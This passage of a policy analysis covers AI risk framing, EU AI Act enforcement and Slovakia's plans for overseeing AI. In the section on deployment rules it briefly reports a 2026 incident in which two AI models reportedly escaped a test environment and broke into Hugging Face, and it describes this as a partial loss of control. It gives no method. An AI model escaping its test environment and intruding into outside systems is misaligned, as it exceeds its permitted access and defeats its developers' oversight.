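For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, depending on their group, while a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different effects of AI.

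The headlines about catastrophe led people to rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main sign that they might was in the second study, where people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.051), and the effect did not appear in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. Every group in that study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

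This is good evidence against the commission's claim about the public, but it does not settle the claim about politicians. A member of parliament has limited time, so a hearing on extinction may displace one on discrimination even if the member worries about both. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, not of months of coverage, and did not include Slovaks. Hoes and Gilardi counted job losses as an immediate harm, whereas the commission listed the "eradication of jobs" among sensational threats.

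A different argument for the commission's emphasis is that talk of extinction may fail to win support for regulation, even if it doesn't draw attention away from anything else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns about extinction had not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when messages are about harms closer to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

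### Whether rules on deployment are enough

Most of the commission's proposals take effect when a company offers a system to users. FLI wanted to intervene earlier, because developers may discover what a model can do only after training it.

An incident in 2026 supports FLI on this point. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. A conformity assessment before a product goes on sale comes too late to prevent an accident during testing. The commission had asked for attention to risks in the "short to medium term", and three years later these included a partial loss of control over AI, though nothing close to extinction.

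The break-in does not mean that training should have stopped. Better isolation of the test might have prevented it, and the commission had asked for the highest standards of security and for regulation of development as well as deployment. A six-month pause in 2023 would have ended long before these tests. FLI has since dropped the time limit. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, listed on its website with about 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. An indefinite ban avoids the objection that six months is too short, but it would be harder to enforce.

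The AI Act sets no limit on training, but it requires companies to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can be before training ends. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

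These powers depend on the office finding out about problems in time. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

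## Who should oversee AI in Slovakia: Bieliková's views and the state's choices

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, but the member states enforce most of the rest of the AI Act. In August 2026 the Slovak government backed a bill under which MIRRI would coordinate enforcement in Slovakia. The ministry would then coordinate the supervision of AI while also promoting it and seeking to organise its purchase for the whole state.

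### What Bieliková has said

Bieliková has taken part in Slovak AI policy since at least 2019, when she worked on a study for the state about an AI centre of excellence. In 2020 she chaired the board of slovak.AI, a platform she helped found.

The positions Bieliková took in KInIT's texts of 2021 and 2023 do not settle which Slovak authority should supervise companies or the state's own systems. The third-party audits she supported, for example, could work under either a ministry or an independent regulator.

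In *Umelá inteligencia: Pripravte sa na budúcnosť*, a 2025 book by Filip Hanker, Ján Trangel and Maroš Žofčin, Bieliková said that AI would increasingly affect entertainment as well as work. She said that people of her time had grown up with technologies, but not with "exponential" ones like AI, which could suddenly reach many areas, and that nobody could ignore this.

The ministry (MIRRI) opens the first chapter of its national AI plan, *Vízia AI pre Slovensko* (2025), usually called the AI vision, with this remark by Bieliková. The remark is about how far AI will spread and gives no opinion on regulation or the state's role, so its inclusion is not evidence that she supports the ministry's plans.

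### An adviser inside the ministry

The government approved the statute of its plenipotentiary for AI on 4 July 2025. Under Vláda SR's *Štatút splnomocnenca vlády Slovenskej republiky pre umelú inteligenciu* (2025), the government appoints and dismisses the plenipotentiary on the prime minister's proposal. The plenipotentiary advises the government, and their main task is to support the development of AI in Slovakia, with the aim of making its use safe, ethical and effective.

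The plenipotentiary helps write policies that affect several ministries and contributes to Slovakia's positions in the EU, the Council of Europe, the OECD and the United Nations. Other duties include attracting foreign investment and helping set up supervisory bodies. Each year the plenipotentiary must report to the government on how Slovakia uses AI. The plenipotentiary has no power to inspect a system, stop a project or fine anyone.

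It also depends heavily on MIRRI. The plenipotentiary is unpaid, the secretariat consists of ministry employees and has no additional budget, and proposals reach the government through the minister. In December 2025 the plenipotentiary was Radoslav Štefánek, who was also a state secretary (deputy minister) at MIRRI, according to the Slovak news agency TASR's report *Informatisation Ministry Presents Its AI Vision for Slovakia*. Holding both posts made it easier for him to work with the ministry but harder to criticise it.

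### The AI vision

Štefánek spent September to November 2025 assessing how ready the state was for AI. He held more than twenty meetings with the heads of ministries and regulators, and three expert round tables on protecting children online, data centres, and language models for public administration. The vision, dated 18 December 2025, is based on this work. The ministry and the plenipotentiary presented it as a starting point for discussion and planned to turn it into a binding national strategy by mid-2026.

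The vision described Slovak use of AI as "islands of excellence in a sea of systemic fragmentation". Each ministry bought AI separately. State registers were full of data, but the data had to be cleaned before anyone could use them for machine learning. Some officials were afraid of breaking data protection law, while others used public AI tools without any safeguards. The vision puts the savings lost through separate purchasing at "millions of euros" but includes no calculation, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

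The proposed remedy is central coordination. MIRRI would set common technical, security and ethical standards and check that other ministries follow them. A new unit of experts would help public bodies specify and manage AI projects. The state would assess and approve AI purchases at a single level and buy common licences in bulk. It would also adapt existing open-source models to Slovak public data, which is much cheaper than building a model from scratch.

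It is less clear how much power the ministry wanted. The vision's summary calls for "hard centralisation" of guidance and coordination, but the chapter on governance describes cooperation and shared responsibility between ministries. The difference would matter if another ministry insisted on buying a system that MIRRI had rejected.

In the vision, MIRRI also proposed strengthening the commission's mandate as a key advisory body that would protect human rights when the state introduces AI. The commission could, for instance, issue opinions on national projects in which AI plays an important part. MIRRI was to examine this by the end of June 2026. The ministry therefore still treated the commission as an existing body in December 2025, two and a half years after the commission's last known opinion.

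This would have considerably changed the commission's work. Its two opinions were mainly about general rules for AI, while the new ones would have been about particular systems, including the ministry's own. But the proposal does not mention access to contracts and test results, or a duty for the ministry to reply. Without them, the experts could say little about how a system performed, and the ministry could ignore their opinions.

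The ministry had firmer plans for protecting children online than for the commission. It proposed a separate law with enforceable duties for online platforms and protection against deepfakes. The law would also set a minimum age for social networks, preferably 16, and limit the commercial exploitation of children through "sharenting", parents posting about their children's lives online.

In February 2026 the ministry presented further safeguards in *Strategický prístup k AI v podmienkach Slovenskej republiky* (MIRRI, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop on government cloud services. Public bodies would have to enter AI systems in a central register before using them. For every system that affects citizens, they would also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. In critical matters AI would only advise, and a person would make any decision with legal effect. An "AI Ethics Board"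 at the ministry would oversee ethical use. It is unclear from the slides whether this board would be the commission under another name, its successor or an additional body.

### The government council

On 8 April 2026 the government approved the statute of its Council for Digital Transformation and AI. The council replaced one set up in 2016 for the digitisation of public administration and the single digital market. According to TASR's *Government to Set-up New Council for Digital Transformation and AI* (2026), the new council has a wider remit than its predecessor, as it also shapes digital policy priorities and examines whether bills on digital matters are consistent with each other.

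The minister for investments and informatisation chairs the council, sets its agenda, and appoints and dismisses its members on the proposal of the bodies they represent. Under the statute, ministries and other state bodies hold 29 of the 42 votes. The other 13 go to local and regional government, employers, trade unions, the IT industry, civil society and researchers. Universities and the Slovak Academy of Sciences have one vote each.

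The commission has no seat on the council. Council members can invite outsiders to a meeting, so someone from the commission could attend, but without a vote. The plenipotentiary is a member but also has no vote. Štefánek may still have had one through his other post, because the council's first vice-chair is the MIRRI state secretary responsible for digital matters.

The government called the council the top coordinating body for digital policy, but its resolutions are only recommendations and do not affect the powers of ministries. It must meet at least twice a year. In a written vote, a member who does not reply in time counts as agreeing, so the chair can easily get a proposal through a large and busy council. AI appears in the council's name and general remit but not in its list of specific tasks, which cover digital services, the digital economy and coordinating legislation. The council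 does not examine products or impose penalties, so it does not supervise AI in the sense of the AI Act.

A dispute over the council's membership has already shown how much depends on the ministry. In November 2026 the ministry did not invite Slovensko.Digital, a civic organisation that has long criticised the state's IT projects, to join. The ministry said the council would deal with AI and the digital agenda, not e-government, according to Teraz.sk's *Rezort investícií nepozval Slovensko.Digital do novej rady pre AI* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which says the council's first task is to coordinate the digitisation of public administration, particularly electronic services for people and companies. The statute reserves three seats for civil society organisations in this field, but the ministry could decide which ones were "relevant".

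### The AI bill and the Office for Digital Integrity

The AI Act applies directly in Slovakia, but a national law has to specify which authorities enforce it and how they impose penalties. The ministry intended an early draft to take effect on 1 January 2026. Under that draft, MIRRI would have had the main responsibility, alongside authorities for particular sectors, according to the *AI Legislative Guide* by Lex Mundi, a network of law firms. Slovakia still had no such law in mid-December 2025, according to *AI laws and regulation in Slovakia* by the law firm CMS. Slovakia was instead adapting existing laws, including its law on the conformity assessment of products.

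By early 2026 the ministry was planning a new body, the Office for Digital Integrity. MIRRI listed its tasks as supervision, guidance and coordination. The draft law made it a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products already on sale or in use comply with the Act.

Teraz.sk's *MIRRI* (2026) reported that the bill went in August to the government's Legislative Council, which reviews draft laws. The bill covers the AI Act and two EU laws on sharing and using data. On 26 August, Teraz.sk's *Vláda* (2026) reported that MIRRI was to coordinate AI oversight and that the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

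The planned office's status is unclear. The ministry may have taken over its tasks, or the ministry may coordinate while the office carries out inspections. The final list of supervisors, any role for the commission and the bill's progress in parliament are also uncertain. Parliament would have to pass the bill by the end of December 2026 for the law to take effect on time.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities and their notifying authorities, which authorise notified bodies. By 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 had named both, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act. The Slovak law would take effect almost seventeen months after the deadline. The delay matters because the bans and several transparency duties already apply, though it matters little for the high-risk rules, which have been postponed.

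If MIRRI coordinates a group of sector regulators, as in the early draft, Slovakia will be like most of the EU. A policy brief by the think tank interface found that by early 2026, 19 member states had named or proposed their authorities, and nearly all had divided market surveillance among existing regulators. Only Poland and Lithuania had chosen a single authority, and only Poland was creating a new institution. Sector regulators already know their industries, and a bank can deal with an inspector it already knows. But each regulator needs staff who understand AI, and they are hard to find in a small country.

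The bill has had political support. In an article for the American Chamber of Commerce in Slovakia, a member of the European AI Board argued that clear and predictable rules would give Slovak companies a head start, because customers would trust their products. In November 2026, Prime Minister Robert Fico called for tough regulation of AI, according to Teraz.sk's *Fico* (2026). Tough rules also need a supervisor with enough staff and powers, and the Slovak ombudsman had already found that the earlier draft fell short on this.

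### Gaps in the protection of rights

Under the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for the documentation of a high-risk system. If the documentation is not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. In November 2024 Slovakia named two such bodies, the ombudsman and the Office for Personal Data Protection. The ombudsman complained that nobody had consulted him first.

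He raised further objections in *Pripomienky verejného ochrancu práv k návrhu zákona o umelej inteligencii* (2026), his comments on the draft law. Slovak law allows him to examine public bodies, but not private companies, courts, prosecutors or police investigators, all of which use high-risk AI. He suggested also involving the Slovak National Centre for Human Rights and the commissioners for children and for people with disabilities, with a clear division of work.

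Suppose a labour office uses software to help decide who receives a benefit, and a bank uses similar software to assess borrowers. Both systems are high-risk. Once the rules apply, the ombudsman could ask for the labour office's documentation, but he would have no power over the bank. The data protection office could examine how the bank handled personal data, but a lending decision can be unfair even when the bank does so correctly. The commission's proposed new mandate would not help the borrower either, because it was for state projects.

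The ombudsman also asked what would happen if the Office for Digital Integrity itself violated people's rights, for example by failing to act on a dangerous system. The draft contained no procedure for this and did not mention his powers. He wanted formal rules for working with the supervisors, and money for lawyers, technical experts and secure equipment. He warned that without these he could not perform the new task in practice. His question about the office also applies to MIRRI if the ministry has taken over its work.

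### Independent experts or ministries

The best argument for coordination by ministries is their authority. A ministry that approves purchases can stop a bad one, while an expert commission can only advise against it. Common standards would also save each office from working out alone what a safe system is, and would make it easier for systems to exchange data.

The main weakness is that the ministry would be judging its own projects. MIRRI wants to automate 40% of the state's routine, rule-based processes by 2030 and to use AI in twenty important kinds of decision, such as analysing the effects of legislation. An official who finds that one of these systems treats people unfairly would delay the ministry's programme. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, but that is harder for an authority that also has targets for increasing the use of AI. Coordination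 through the council would not solve the problem, because the minister chairs it and other ministries can disregard its recommendations.

Independent experts have less reason to defend a project and can criticise it in public. They may also notice technical faults that an official would miss. But they can do little when a ministry disagrees.

Experts can also have conflicts of interest, including those who don't work for companies. In its vision, MIRRI suggested that Slovak academics might develop AI tools for the state. If the commission then gave opinions on those tools, some members could be assessing the work of their own universities or institutes. Those members would need to declare their interest and abstain from the vote.

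In its 2023 opinion, the commission set a similar standard for notified bodies, demanding that they be independent, competent and free of conflicts of interest. The AI Act also requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses and to have staff with the necessary expertise. But providers can usually choose among notified bodies, which gives those bodies a commercial reason to be lenient. The commission's demand applied to the organisations that check products, not the authorities that supervise the market, so it does not show that the commission wanted an independent regulator.

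Slovakia could combine the two approaches, and the vision partly did this by pairing central coordination with a stronger commission. For this to work, the commission would need access to project documents and the right to publish its opinions, and the ministry would have to respond to those opinions before a system goes into use.
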